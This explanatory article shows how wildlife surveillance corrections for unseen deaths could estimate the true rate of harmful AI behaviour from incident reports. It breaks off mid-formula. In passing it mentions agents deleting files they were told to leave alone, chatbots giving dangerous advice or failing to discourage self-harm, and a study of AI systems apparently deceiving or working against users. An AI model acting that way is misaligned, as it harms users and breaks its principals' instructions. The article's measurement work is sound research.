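# Estimating how common harmful AI behaviour is from user reports, using methods from wildlife disease surveillance

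## Why does a count of reports not give the true rate?

Wildlife disease surveillance is the continuing collection of information about illness in free-living animals to guide action. Much of it starts when a hunter or walker happens to find a dead animal and reports it. Some days later, a veterinary laboratory examines the carcass. The public record of harmful AI behaviour grows in a similar way. A user notices that a chatbot has given dangerous advice, or that a software agent has deleted files it was told to leave alone, and complains in public. A journalist writes about it, and a volunteer or a computer program adds the story to an incident database, a public collection of reported AI harms.

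The two best-known databases of this kind give counts, not rates of harm. The AI Incident Database, whose editors review each submission by hand, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which gathers news stories automatically in many languages. The monitor's count reached 435 in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025.

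*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) borrows from epidemiology to address this problem, because with AI systems, as with pathogens, the size of the exposed population is unknown and reports are patchy. Disease is harder to count in wildlife than in humans because sick animals don't go to a doctor, so wildlife biologists have had to develop corrections for unseen cases. The question is which of those corrections also work for AI reports, and what data each would need.

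### The terms

Passive surveillance means learning about a problem from cases that people happen to notice and choose to report. *General Guidelines for Surveillance of Diseases, Pathogens and Toxic Agents* (World Organisation for Animal Health and International Union for Conservation of Nature, 2024), a guide for wildlife authorities, gives the example of a park ranger who reports a sick animal seen on patrol. Most contributors to the AI Incident Database also work passively, submitting articles they have read that describe an incident.

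Active surveillance means looking for cases by a plan. WOAH and IUCN give the example of a team that walks set lines across an area looking for wombats with mange, a skin disease. An AI developer does the equivalent when it searches a planned sample of its conversation logs for a defined kind of harm. A planned sample is not necessarily random. Sleeman, Brand and Wright (2012), in *Strategies for Wildlife Disease Surveillance*, point out that wild animals are often sampled by convenience, whatever the intended design. Biologists also disagree about which surveillance is active and which is passive. *Passive Surveillance as a Key Tool for African Swine Fever Eradication*, a study from Sardinia, counts wild boar killed by cars as active surveillance, while Aguilar, Coronado and colleagues (2026), in *Early African Swine Fever Dynamics in Wild Boar After Reemergence in Catalonia*, count them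 as passive.

Prevalence is the share of a defined population that has a condition, such as the share of living boar in a district that carry the swine fever virus. OpenAI has stated that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is a prevalence among users, based on what they write. The share of ChatGPT's answers that are harmful is a different prevalence, measured in a population of answers. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, shows how much the rate depends on the population chosen in hospitals, where one could divide the same harms by the number of outputs a model produced, clinical decisions it informed, or patient visits during which it was running.

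Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm in a period. For an animal disease, it is the number of animals that could catch it, which often nobody knows. Hunting records gave an estimate of 5 to 10 boar per square kilometre around the Catalan outbreak, but Aguilar and colleagues warn that this may miss boar that live near people and never encounter hunters. For AI, Mengesha and colleagues combined user numbers, web traffic shares and OpenAI's percentage to estimate that people in the United States sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 12 million conversations in 2025. Self-driving cars are the exception, Santoro notes, because regulators can obtain the miles driven.

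The number of reports depends partly on effort, which is how much people searched, reported or tested, regardless of what they found. When bird flu reached Switzerland in 2006, the wildlife health centre in Bern received many more dead birds than usual, even though all the suspected flu cases went to a different laboratory, in Zurich. Ryser-Degiorgis (2013), in *Wildlife health investigations*, attributes the rise to greater awareness, because people had started to look at dead birds. The AI Incident Database relies on a small group for most of its submissions. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions it had received. If the busiest of them stopped contributing, the count would fall even though AI systems were no safer.

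Positivity, the share of tested or reviewed items that turn out to be cases, is the number most easily mistaken for prevalence. In Catalonia, laboratories tested 1,483 boar between November 2025 and February 2026. They found the virus in 28.2% of animals from passive surveillance, which here included organised carcass searches with dogs, but in only 0.9% of animals that teams had trapped or shot by plan. The overall figure of 13.6% is not the prevalence in any boar population, and it would have been higher had the teams trapped fewer animals. Similarly, *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public records about AI agents, systems that act through software tools, and in 184 of them (38%) somebody suffered real harm. These include 179 of the 202 records of attacks seen in the wild and failures without an attacker, but only 5 of the 285 security disclosures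 and research demonstrations. The 38% therefore depends on how many demonstrations researchers published, and Kumar and colleagues decline to treat it as a risk of using agents.

### From a carcass to a result, and from an output to a database

Several things have to happen before a dead animal becomes a positive test. Someone has to find the carcass before scavengers remove it or it decays. In a training scenario invented by WOAH and IUCN, rangers on patrol find a dead antelope, photograph it and record its position. They tell the site manager, who informs the veterinary services. The veterinary services ask whether anyone else has seen sick animals and decide whether to send a sampling team. A laboratory tests samples only if the team goes out, and a sample from a badly decayed body may not give a reliable result. Ryser-Degiorgis writes that people find and examine only a very small portion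 of dead wildlife.

*Sensitivity of Bovine Tuberculosis Surveillance in Wildlife in France* gives probabilities for two of these steps, based on expert opinion. The most likely chance that someone detects a dead or dying adult boar is 15%. The chance that the finder then collects it is most likely 3% in districts with a low risk of tuberculosis, and anywhere between 10% and 80% in high-risk districts. One reason for the difference is that hunters' associations pay for the analysis in low-risk districts but are reimbursed elsewhere. Multiplying the most likely values gives about one dead boar in 220 reaching the laboratory from a low-risk district. Using the middle of the range for high-risk districts gives about one in 15. Two districts with the same number of infected carcasses could therefore differ fifteenfold in their counts.

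Suppose a chatbot tells a woman to stop taking a medicine she needs, and she falls ill. For the case to be counted, she or her doctor has to connect the illness with the advice rather than with her age or her heart. The conversation must still be saved in her account. She has to tell someone who will publish it, and the database has to pick up what they publish. The case must also fit the database's definition. The AI Incident Database includes near harms, for example, while the OECD monitor classifies an event that could plausibly have led to harm separately, as a hazard. Mengesha and colleagues call these six filters detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope.

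### The basic equation

Both chains reduce to one line of arithmetic:

expected true reports = exposure × prevalence × detection probability × reporting probability

Detection probability is the chance that someone notices an existing case. Reporting probability is the chance that a noticed case is reported and recorded. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* makes a similar distinction in public health, between patients who never seek care and patients who seek it but whose cases the health system fails to pass on. For the antelope, detection covers whether the carcass remains and is found, and reporting covers everything from the rangers' message to the laboratory. For the chatbot, detection covers noticing the harm and tracing it to the AI, and reporting covers the later filters. The distinction is useful because different changes affect each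 probability. For example, a trained dog raises the probability of detection, while refunding the laboratory bill raises the probability of reporting.

The total in a database also contains entries that match no separate case, such as mistakes, duplicates and general articles about a trend. These false reports are a term to add, not a factor to multiply by:

expected recorded reports = expected true reports + expected false reports

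Suppose that two kinds of harm each have a million conversations in which to occur, and leave false reports aside for the moment.

| | Rare harm, often reported | Common harm, seldom reported |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (conversations) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Prevalence | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Harmful conversations | 100 | 10,000 |
| Detection probability | 50% | 5% |
| Reporting probability | 40% | 4% |
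| Expected true reports | 20 | 20 |

One harm is a hundred times as common as the other, yet the counts are equal. Waiting for more reports does not help, because two million conversations would produce about 40 reports of each harm, which would give a more precise estimate of the product of the four factors but leave the individual factors as uncertain as before. In statistical terms, the count does not identify the prevalence. It gives only a lower bound, and only once the exposure is known and false reports have been removed. Since no probability can exceed one, 20 true reports from a million conversations suggest a prevalence of at least about 20 in a million. The true prevalence in the right-hand column is five hundred times that.

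False reports can make a count too high even as a minimum estimate. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for 2025 cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and general articles, three individual cases remained. Wildlife agencies have an advantage because they can confirm cases with laboratory tests. Of the 687 boar from passive surveillance in Catalonia, 493 tested negative and were not counted as cases.

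The same study by Mengesha and colleagues includes an AI example in which reports rose while the estimated rate of harm fell. They found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and twelve for 2025, a sixfold rise. Using OpenAI's figures, they estimated that the actual number of harmful conversations in the United States rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, or about 1.7 times. The number of conversations in which such harm could occur rose from about 4 million to about 12 million, so the estimated share that were harmful fell from 60% to 33%.

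Those percentages probably make the harm look more common than it was. OpenAI measured its models' bad answers on conversations it described as challenging, and Mengesha and colleagues applied the result to all conversations of this type, on every company's chatbot. But only six of the database's twelve entries for 2025 were individual cases, or about one for every 670,000 harmful conversations in the estimate. Even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, the database would still have missed nearly all harmful conversations.

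Santoro lists four changes that could explain a doubling of reported AI harms: systems fail more often, people detect more failures, people report more of them, or companies have deployed twice as much AI. These are the four factors in the equation, so doubling any one of them doubles the count.

### Finding, following and measuring

How much the difference between the count and the true rate matters depends on what the reports are for. Sleeman and colleagues advise agencies to choose a surveillance programme's objective first, because objectives can conflict.

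One confirmed case is enough to show that a problem exists, and a biased search is an advantage for finding one. Passive surveillance found 194 of the 201 infected boar in Catalonia, although teams tested more animals through active surveillance. Passive surveillance is not necessarily quick. Aguilar and colleagues estimate from the state of the carcasses that about 26 infected boar had died by the day someone detected the first one. For AI, Kumar and colleagues' catalogue yields no failure rate, but it does show that some kinds of failure exist. It contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, whereas all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a standard security test for agents, begin with an attack. A developer who relied on InjecAgent alone would not be looking for a kind of failure that has already happened in public.

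Reports can show a trend even if the probabilities of detection and reporting are low and unknown, but those probabilities must stay roughly constant so that they cancel when one year's count is divided by another's. Someone must also keep track of exposure and false reports. Following a trend conflicts with catching a new disease early, because for early detection an agency should move its searches every year to wherever the risk now seems highest. Sleeman and colleagues note that this makes one year's results incomparable with the next year's.

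Estimating prevalence is the most demanding aim. It needs the exposure, and also either a representative sample of the whole population or a measurement of how likely a case is to enter the record. That likelihood can be measured by checking the reports against a calibration sample, which is either a representative sample or a set of known cases. Wildlife agencies collect theirs through fieldwork, which can be laborious. Ryser-Degiorgis describes six months of trapping in Switzerland that produced four lynx, despite three capture systems and the help of numerous biologists, vets, hunters and game wardens. For AI, most of the conversations already exist as logs on company servers, but outsiders cannot read them. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collected public posts on X about AI systems that appeared to deceive their users or work against them. It concludes that the true rate is almost certainly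 higher than its data suggest, and that nobody can determine by how much without the developers' internal monitoring data.

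## How do biologists estimate the deaths that nobody finds?

To estimate deaths, biologists work backwards along the chain that leads from a carcass to a record. They take the number of carcasses on record and divide it by the chance that a dead animal gets that far:

estimated deaths = carcasses recorded ÷ (probability that the carcass remains × probability that someone finds it × probability that the finder reports it)

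The detection probability combines the chance that a carcass remains with the chance that someone finds it. Each chance applies only to carcasses that have passed the previous step.

Suppose a county records 30 dead deer after an outbreak. If 60% of carcasses last long enough for someone to find them, people find 25% of those, and half of the finds are reported, then the record includes 7.5% of the dead deer. Dividing 30 by 0.075 gives 400 deaths, or about 13 for each recorded carcass.

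If people find only 15% of the remaining carcasses, the same 30 records imply about 667 deaths, and the county's files would not show which figure is right. A wrong probability can distort the estimate more than chance does. With 400 deaths and a 7.5% chance of each being recorded, the count would fall between 25 and 35 about two times in three, which would put the estimate between 333 and 467. Biologists therefore have to measure the probabilities in the field, which requires a set of deaths they already know about.

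### Putting out carcasses

One way to estimate how many deaths go unreported is to put out a known number of decoys and count how many are reported. West Nile virus, which mosquitoes carry, kills many American crows, and health agencies in the United States used reports of dead crows to track its spread. In July 2003, and again in September, researchers in DeKalb County, Georgia, laid out 400 crow decoys along randomly chosen routes through urban and rural areas. Each decoy had a label with instructions for reporting it.

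Of the decoys in the urban area, people found about 61% and reported 27%. In the rural area, they found 29% and reported 10%. The same number of dead crows would therefore have produced nearly three times as many reports in the urban area, and a map of the reports would have shown more virus there even if the virus was equally common in both areas.

The gap also shows why one average probability is not enough. Suppose that each area reports 30 dead crows. Correcting the areas separately gives about 110 dead crows in town and 291 in the country, for a total of 401. Pooling the 60 reports and dividing by the average probability gives only 319, because the average overstates how likely a dead crow in the country is to be reported.

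Scavengers don't eat decoys, so the researchers used real carcasses to measure the probability of remaining. In July and September 2004 they put out 96 crows and 96 house sparrows in three Georgia counties, with motion-sensitive cameras beside some of them. Within six days, 82% had disappeared or decayed. Crows tended to last longer than the smaller sparrows. A carcass lasted 2.1 days on average in urban areas and 1.6 days in rural ones, where scavengers were more active. Rural deaths were therefore more likely to go uncounted, because the carcasses disappeared sooner, fewer people found them, and fewer reports followed.

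These figures probably overstate how often people report real dead crows, because the decoys carried labels with instructions and real crows don't. If so, an estimate of deaths corrected using the decoys would still be too low.

### Following animals until they die

Biologists can also fit living animals with radio collars and track them until they die, so that they record deaths whether or not anyone would have found the body. *Mortality patterns and detection bias from carcass data* (Stenglein, Van Deelen and colleagues, 2015) applies this method to wolves in Wisconsin. The study covers 208 collared wolves that died between 1979 and 2012, and 668 wolves without collars that people found dead in the same period. *Survival of Wisconsin's gray wolves from endangered to harvested, 1980–2013* (Stenglein, 2014) lists the causes of death in full, and they are very different in the two groups.

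| Cause of death | Collared wolves | Wolves without collars |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal killing | 33% | 18% |
| Disease, other wolves and other natural causes | 28% | 5% |
| Vehicles | 10% | 39% |
| Legal killing | 13% | 30% |
| Other or unknown | 16% | 8% |

Among collared wolves in Wisconsin, illegal killing was more than three times as common a cause of death as cars. Anyone who relied on chance finds would conclude that cars were the greatest danger, because a wolf hit by a car lies beside a road. A wolf that died of mange may lie deep in a forest, and a person who shot one illegally has a reason to hide it.

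Biologists also need the population size to turn the comparison into a probability. Suppose 500 wolves live in a region and 4% of the collared ones die of disease during a winter. Disease should then have killed about 20 wolves. If people report three such carcasses, about 15% of these deaths reach the record. The calculation does not give separate probabilities that a carcass remains, is found and is reported, but the correction needs only their product. Stenglein's model follows the same logic for each season and cause of death, and also allows for uncertainty in the wolf count.

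Stenglein and colleagues estimate that people miss more than half of the carcasses of wolves without collars. For deaths from natural, illegal and unknown causes, the chance of detection was lowest in winter, at 0.113 to 0.176, so each carcass found represents about six to nine deaths. Legal kills and vehicle strikes are much easier to detect, so a single correction factor for all dead wolves would overstate road deaths and understate deaths from disease and poaching.

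Collar data can also be biased. If a poacher destroys the collar, biologists lose the signal and may record a dead wolf as missing. Stenglein estimates that 15% of dead wolves were misclassified this way. The collar data would then contain too few illegal killings, and the calculated chance of finding an illegally killed wolf would be too high. The collared wolves also came mostly from heavily forested areas and included proportionally fewer pups and yearlings than the carcasses people found.

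A calibration can also go out of date. Stenglein tested whether the number of dead wolves without collars, excluding legal kills, could be a cheap way to estimate population size. From 2003 to 2010 it explained 69% of the variation in the official winter counts, and it then predicted 826 wolves for the winter of 2011–12, close to the official 848. In 2012, when Wisconsin opened a wolf hunting season, people turned in only 42 such carcasses. The same formula gives 657 wolves from that number, about a fifth below the official count of 809 to 834. Stenglein suspects that people had begun reporting fewer of the dead wolves they found.

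### When searchers pass the same carcass several times

Many carcass records come from people who were out for some other purpose and drove the same road again two days later. For these records, biologists can no longer treat the chance that a carcass remains and the chance that someone finds it as separate. A driver who misses a dead zebra on Monday may see it on Wednesday if scavengers have left enough of it.

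Bellan, Gimenez and colleagues (2013), in *A hierarchical distance sampling approach to estimating mortality rates from opportunistic carcass surveillance data*, deal with this problem in Etosha National Park, Namibia, where anthrax kills zebra every year towards the end of the wet season. Researchers there reported carcasses that they saw while driving to other fieldwork. Bellan and colleagues combined the reports with three further sets of data:

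- **Trips.** Researchers wrote down which roads they drove each day, with the road network divided into stretches of about 5 kilometres. Without these logs, a road with no carcasses would look the same as a road that nobody had driven.
- **Distance from the road.** Satellite collars on 27 living zebra gave 52,745 positions. Assuming that zebra die where they live, these show how many carcasses to expect at each distance.
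- **Visibility over time.** Cameras at 31 fresh carcasses recorded when vultures and other birds were present, when only jackals, hyenas or lions were, and when the carcass lay alone.

The chance of spotting a carcass from the road falls with its distance y as exp(−(y/σ)²), where a larger σ means the chance falls more slowly. The value of σ was about seven times as large for a carcass with birds as for a fresh carcass with no scavengers, so drivers could spot the birds from about seven times as far away.

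Each trip past a carcass gives another chance to spot it. Suppose a driver passes a carcass on the day of death, when vultures are circling and the chance of spotting it is 50%. Someone else passes three days later, when the chance is down to 20%. The probability that at least one of them spots it is 1 − (0.5 × 0.8), or 60%, so a carcass found under these conditions counts as 1/0.6, or about 1.7 deaths. On a road that had only the later trip, a carcass would count as five deaths. Adding up these counts for all the carcasses found gives the estimated number of deaths, which statisticians call a Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Since nobody knows when each zebra died, the model allows for death on any of the previous five days, and gives more weight to days that fit the scavengers present and the recent trips.

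From February to May 2010, researchers who logged their trips found 72 zebra carcasses within 800 metres of the roads. From this count, the method gives an estimate of 272 deaths (95% confidence interval 208 to 592). Laboratory tests confirmed anthrax in 50 of the 72. If anthrax was equally common among the carcasses nobody found, it killed about 189 zebra in the area, or 3.8 times the confirmed number.

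The collar data changed the estimate considerably. If Bellan and colleagues had assumed that zebra were spread evenly on either side of the road, they would have estimated 366 deaths. Drivers found fewer carcasses far from the roads partly because they missed some and partly because fewer zebra were there. Assuming an even spread attributes the whole decline to missed carcasses, which makes the correction too large.

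Bellan and colleagues also tested the method on simulated outbreaks, where they knew the true number of deaths. With 300 deaths, the average estimate over 100 simulations was between 296 and 313, depending on how the carcasses were distributed. Single estimates were much less accurate, with a typical error of more than 80 deaths. The method is therefore right on average, but a park has only one outbreak a year, so its estimate for that year could be far off.

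The weighting also works only for places that somebody visits. The figure of 272 covers only deaths in the strips along the roads, and only on days when someone drove past within the next five days. A zebra that died several kilometres from any road had no chance of being found, so weighting the other carcasses cannot account for it. Bellan and colleagues therefore treat their anthrax estimate as a lower bound for the whole outbreak.

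### Letting two observers measure each other

Some animals hit by vehicles are thrown clear of the road or crawl away to die, so their carcasses are not on the road to be counted. Gómez-Peña, D'Amico and colleagues, in *A novel method to estimate actual infrastructure-induced mortality by integrating sampling biases*, account for this with a Bayesian model, which combines what biologists already believe about each probability with new counts. The model multiplies the chance that the animal dies on the road, the chance that the carcass persists until the survey, and the chance that an observer sees it.

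Biologists estimate the observation probability from repeated counts. Two observers cover the same stretch of road ten minutes apart, so that practically the same carcasses are there for both. Suppose there are 20 carcasses and each observer sees 90% of them. Their counts will average 18 and usually differ by one or two. If there are 180 carcasses and each observer sees 10%, the counts will again average 18 but typically differ by four or five. Biologists can therefore use the size of the disagreement to estimate how much the observers miss, without placing any carcasses themselves.

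Gómez-Peña and colleagues surveyed 27 kilometres of road in south-western Spain each month from February to May 2023, on foot, by bicycle and by car. They recorded 650 carcasses and could estimate totals for six groups of animals.

| Group | Carcasses seen per km | Estimated deaths per km | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songbirds and other passerines | 8.04 | 48.92 | 6.1 |
| Lizards | 7.37 | 15.22 | 2.1 |
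| Rabbits and hares | 2.67 | 7.00 | 2.6 |
| Small mammals | 1.59 | 7.64 | 4.8 |
| Carnivores | 0.89 | 5.49 | 6.2 |
| Snakes | 0.63 | 8.84 | 14.0 |

The correction changes the ranking as well as the totals. Snakes are last in the raw count but third in the estimate, although that estimate is shaky because it is based on only 17 dead snakes. Even people on foot overlooked many carcasses, since the surveyors saw 134 only from bicycles.

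Repeated counts cannot measure what happened before the observers arrived. If half the carcasses had vanished overnight, both observers would miss them and their counts would agree just as closely. The model therefore takes the other two probabilities from earlier research. The chance of dying on the road comes from 150 observed collisions, and the chance of a carcass persisting comes largely from a single study of Mediterranean roads. In simulations, the estimates became worse when these starting values were vague or when persistence varied widely from day to day. Estimates for amphibians and some reptiles were too low, probably because their bodies disappear so fast that most surveys find none. The Bayesian approach carries uncertainty about each probability through to the final range, but the probabilities still have to be measured.

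### Checking the reporting system before a disease arrives

The same arithmetic can also be used to check whether people are reporting enough carcasses, given an expected number of deaths. For African swine fever, veterinary authorities have a rule of thumb that in an area free of the disease, the number of boar found dead each year should equal about 1% of the estimated population. About 10% of boar die of natural causes in a year, and people should report at least 10% of the carcasses, so a population of 1,000 boar should have about 100 deaths and at least 10 reports. The rule comes from *African swine fever in wild boar ecology and biosecurity* by Guberti and Khomenko (2019), a handbook that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization published with partners, as reprinted in *African swine fever in wild boar*, a series of articles on the farming website The Pig Site.

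An area that reports no dead boar is therefore a cause for concern, because boar die everywhere. If the swine fever virus arrived there, people would probably miss the first carcasses. The rule lets biologists test the reporting system before an outbreak begins.

Each number in the rule is uncertain, however. Natural mortality varies from place to place, and The Pig Site notes that the hunting statistics behind many boar population figures are often questionable. If an area with an official population of 1,000 reports five carcasses, people there may be reporting half as many as they should, or the area may have only 500 boar. *African swine fever in wild boar* (More, Miranda and colleagues, 2018), an opinion for the European Food Safety Authority, states that uninfected areas need estimates of all three quantities: boar density, normal mortality, and the probability of detecting a dead animal.

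The 10% reporting share is better understood as a target than as a measurement. French expert estimates for bovine tuberculosis imply that about one dead boar in 220 reaches the laboratory in low-risk districts, less than a twentieth of the 10% target. In high-risk districts, about one in 15 does, which is much closer to the target.

Gervasi, Marcon and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of the Efficiency of Active and Passive Surveillance*, simulated how much the share of recovered carcasses matters. They introduced the virus into populations of 100, 400 and 1,000 boar, in which hunters shot 40% of the animals each year and people recovered either 10% or 50% of the infected carcasses. They then compared carcass finds with tests on the hunted boar.

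In the first year, carcasses were a much better source than hunted boar. In the population of 100 boar, carcasses revealed the virus in every simulation, while hunting revealed it in only 43%. People found about ten times as many infected carcasses as hunters shot infected boar, and 20 to 40 times as many when they recovered half of the carcasses. This advantage shrank as the virus became rare, and by the eighth year each method had only about a 20% chance of detecting it.

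Gervasi and colleagues next raised each setting in the model by 10% to see how much sooner the virus would be detected. Only the carcass search rate shortened the time to detection proportionally. Raising the hunting rate by 10% cut the time to detection through hunting by just 3%. These percentages will not hold exactly in a real forest, because the model makes simplifying assumptions, such as that every boar is equally likely to meet every other. But the reason for the result applies more generally. Swine fever kills nearly every boar it infects, so infected boar accumulate as carcasses, which hunters do not look for.

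The carcass formula also has a limit that matters in the late years of the simulation. When people find no carcasses, it estimates zero deaths, whatever the probability of finding one. But if people recover 10% of carcasses and five infected boar die, there is a 59% chance that nobody finds any of them. With 28 deaths, the chance is still about 5%. A count of zero is therefore compatible with a couple of dozen deaths, and an agency that wants to declare an area free of the virus has to report that upper limit instead of the estimate. If people recovered half of the carcasses, the chance of missing all five deaths would be only 3%.

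### Comparing reported deaths with a census

Biologists have sometimes counted the living animals before and after an outbreak, which lets them check reported deaths without relying on carcasses. One example is the great skua, a large brown seabird. Almost all of Britain's great skuas breed in Scotland, where bird flu struck their colonies in 2022. In *The incursion of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza (HPAI) into North Atlantic seabird populations*, Cunningham, Gamble and colleagues reported more than 2,600 known deaths by September, or 13% of the UK population, including 1,400 on the island of Foula. They warned that the total would be a substantial underestimate, because it came mostly from colonies and left out birds that died at sea or in remote places.

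*Avian Influenza*, from the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds, reports that when surveyors returned in the summer of 2023, breeding numbers had fallen by 76% across the skua's Scottish range. Dividing 76 by 13 suggests that nearly six birds had disappeared for every one reported dead.

That ratio is only a rough undercount factor. Tremlett, Cleasby and colleagues (2024), in *Declines in UK breeding populations of seabird species of conservation concern*, estimate that the UK had 2,909 occupied skua territories in 2023, 73% fewer than in the census of 2015 to 2021. That implies an earlier total of about 10,800 and a loss of about 7,900 territories. If both birds in each lost pair died, there were about 15,700 deaths, or six for each one reported. But a territory can also empty when one bird dies and the survivor does not breed that year. If that happened everywhere, 7,900 deaths would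 explain the decline, and the factor would be three. It would be lower still if some territories were empty because both birds were alive but did not breed that year. It would be higher if young birds moved into vacant territories, because the census would miss the deaths of the birds they replaced.

The decline and the count of 2,600 also cover different periods. The RSPB notes that observers had already recorded the virus in great skuas in the summer of 2021, and more birds may have died between September 2022 and the 2023 survey. Any deaths in those periods would be part of the decline but not of the 2,600. The time since the previous count also varied between sites, according to the RSPB, so the decline includes changes from before the outbreak, as well as the effects of storms and food shortages. Tremlett and colleagues call bird flu the likely main cause of the decline, so other causes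 may have contributed. A factor of three to six is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but the true factor could be lower or higher, and it would be unwise to apply this estimate to another species or year.

The census also helps biologists interpret later reports. With about a quarter of the territories left, people would find far fewer dead skuas even if the virus kept killing the same share each year. Likewise, Marcello D'Amico, a biologist who worked on the Spanish road model, says in an article from the Doñana Biological Station that a road with few dead animals may be one where earlier collisions have already killed most of the population.

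## How do they correct for uneven searching, reporting and testing?

The crow decoys in Georgia showed that a map of reports partly reflects where people live. Biologists could measure the chance of detection in every district with decoys or collars, but few agencies can afford that. Cheaper corrections use data the agency already has to estimate how hard people were looking, such as the number of residents in a district or the number of deaths they reported from other causes. These corrections make districts or years comparable with one another, but they do not give the true number of deaths.

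### Comparing reports with an expected number

West Nile virus was expected in the Canadian province of British Columbia in 2004, as it had already reached neighbouring areas. Residents reported 1,292 dead crows, ravens, jays and magpies on a website, and health districts sent in 1,437 carcasses for testing. The virus did not turn up anywhere in the province that year, so any differences between districts in these numbers had to come from something else. This made 2004 a good year for checking the reporting system.

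David, Mak and colleagues (2007), in *A bird's eye view*, calculated how many of these birds each of the 83 districts should have contributed. For each district, they multiplied its area, its density of people, and its density of crows and related birds according to a yearly volunteer count. They then divided the provincial total among the districts in proportion to these products. A district with 2% of the sum of the products should have supplied 2% of the website reports, or about 26.

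Twelve districts reported significantly fewer dead birds than expected, and 21 reported significantly more. Eleven districts had significantly fewer carcasses sent to the laboratory than expected, and 26 had significantly more. David and colleagues used a 5% significance level, so chance alone would make only about four of the 83 districts differ significantly.

Local beliefs about risk probably explain some of the differences. Five of the 12 districts with too few reports were on Vancouver Island, where officials thought the virus was unlikely to arrive first. Most of the districts that tested more birds than expected were in the east and south-east, close to places that already had the virus. If the virus had arrived everywhere at once, a map of positive crows would still have shown more of it in the east. In 2005, after David and colleagues had shared their results, Vancouver Island sent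 in notably more carcasses. Anyone comparing the two years without knowing the results had been shared might have concluded that more crows were dying there.

Vancouver sent in 209 carcasses, more than any other district, but still fewer than its expected number under the formula. David and colleagues suspect that the expected number was too high. The formula multiplies human density by area, which gives population, so the expected number rises in proportion to population. But once people have found most of a city's dead crows, additional residents can't find many more. The formula also assumes that crows die at the same rate everywhere, so a district where another disease was killing crows would appear to have keen reporters.

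Population is also a crude measure of effort because some people report more than others. *The Influence of Sociodemographic Factors on the Engagement of Citizens* (Thomas-Bachli, Pearl and colleagues, 2020) studied 12,295 phone calls about dead crows and related birds in Ontario in 2002, when West Nile virus was spreading there. After allowing for other differences, postal districts where at least 80% of homes were in high-rise buildings had 46% fewer calls per resident than other districts. The rate was higher where more households had children, and lower further north.

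If an agency adjusted its map for all of these factors, it might also remove some real differences. For example, fewer crows may live among tower blocks, and Thomas-Bachli and colleagues had no good data on where the crows were. Part of the 46% could therefore be due to fewer dead crows rather than people being less willing to phone.

### A hotspot made by one observer

Correcting for population works only if people search and report more where more people live, and a single enthusiast can make that untrue. *Identifying avian influenza hotspots in wild birds in the Netherlands* (Petie, de Freitas Costa and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to estimate the probability that each dead bird volunteers reported between 2016 and 2022 had died of bird flu. That probability depends mostly on how many other dead birds people reported within 25 kilometres and ten days.

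The model showed a high risk west of Amsterdam from 2016 to 2019, even though the Netherlands had no reported bird flu in 2019. Petie and colleagues call the area "Roy's hotspot", after Roy Slaterus, a co-author who reported dead birds there every month. Many dead birds count as a sign of disease in the model, so his regular reports looked like an outbreak. He supplied 21% of all the reports in the analysis. The ten most active reporters together supplied 39%, while 51% came from people who reported only once.

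When they removed all of his reports, the model's accuracy did not change. They measured accuracy by how well the model could distinguish 982 known outbreaks from the same places on the same dates in 2019. This is an average over the whole country, so it can stay the same even when one part of the map is badly wrong.

Petie and colleagues also tried adding a measure of reporting activity, based on deaths from causes other than disease, such as windows, traffic and cats. This did not make the model more accurate either, and the version they chose, the simplest of the best performers, leaves it out. One reason may be that each outbreak and its 2019 comparison share a location and therefore the same reporting activity. Choosing a model by its accuracy can thus leave in a bias that someone who knew the volunteers would have recognised. A hotspot created by one observer's reports may still contain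 disease, and laboratories confirmed several cases in the same area between 2020 and 2022.

### Negative reports as a measure of effort

The correction is easy when searchers record their effort. Surveyors on the Dutch coast note how many kilometres they walk, so biologists can divide the number of dead birds by the distance. *Effect of 2020–21 and 2021–22 Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5 Epidemics* (Caliendo, Kleyheeg and colleagues, 2024) could then compare the bird flu summer of 2022 with surveys from the previous 40 years. The number of dead gannets in July was 66 times the average.

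People who find dead frogs in their garden ponds keep no such records. From 1992 to 2013, the Frog Mortality Project collected their reports in the UK. Many described signs of ranavirus, which causes a deadly disease in amphibians. Over time these reports came from more of the country, but so did reports of frogs that had died of other causes. A map of the reports therefore could not show whether the virus was spreading or people in more places had simply started reporting dead frogs.

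*Reconstructing the emergence of a lethal infectious disease of wildlife* (Price, Garner and colleagues, 2016) used the second kind of report to correct the first. It counted a report as positive if it described ulcers, red spots or decaying limbs and involved at least five animals. Of 4,460 reports, 1,446 were positive and 3,014 were negative. The signs are a fairly good guide to ranavirus. In an earlier investigation, a laboratory found the virus at 23 of 24 sites where people had reported such signs and at none of the three sites where they had not, although three is a small number.

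Both kinds of report require a pond with frogs and a person who watches it and knows about the project. In a simplified form:

positive reports = ponds × reporting probability × rate of ranavirus outbreaks

negative reports = ponds × reporting probability × rate of other frog deaths

Dividing the first line by the second cancels both the number of ponds and the reporting probability. Suppose one district has 20 positive and 40 negative reports, and another has 10 of each. The first has twice as many positive reports, but its ratio of positive to negative reports is 0.5, compared with 1 in the second. If other frog deaths are equally common in both districts, ranavirus is twice as common in the second.

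Price and colleagues put this idea into a Poisson model, which describes how many events to expect when they happen at random at some average rate. For a district with N negative reports, the part of the model that uses them has this form:

log(expected positive reports) = log(N) + a + b × x

Here x is a feature of the district, such as its human population density, and the model estimates a and b from the data. The term log(N) is the offset, a known quantity whose multiplier is fixed at one instead of estimated. Doubling N doubles the expected number of positive reports, so a and b describe only the differences that remain after allowing for effort.

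The full model gives the rate λ of new outbreaks at time t and place s as a sum:

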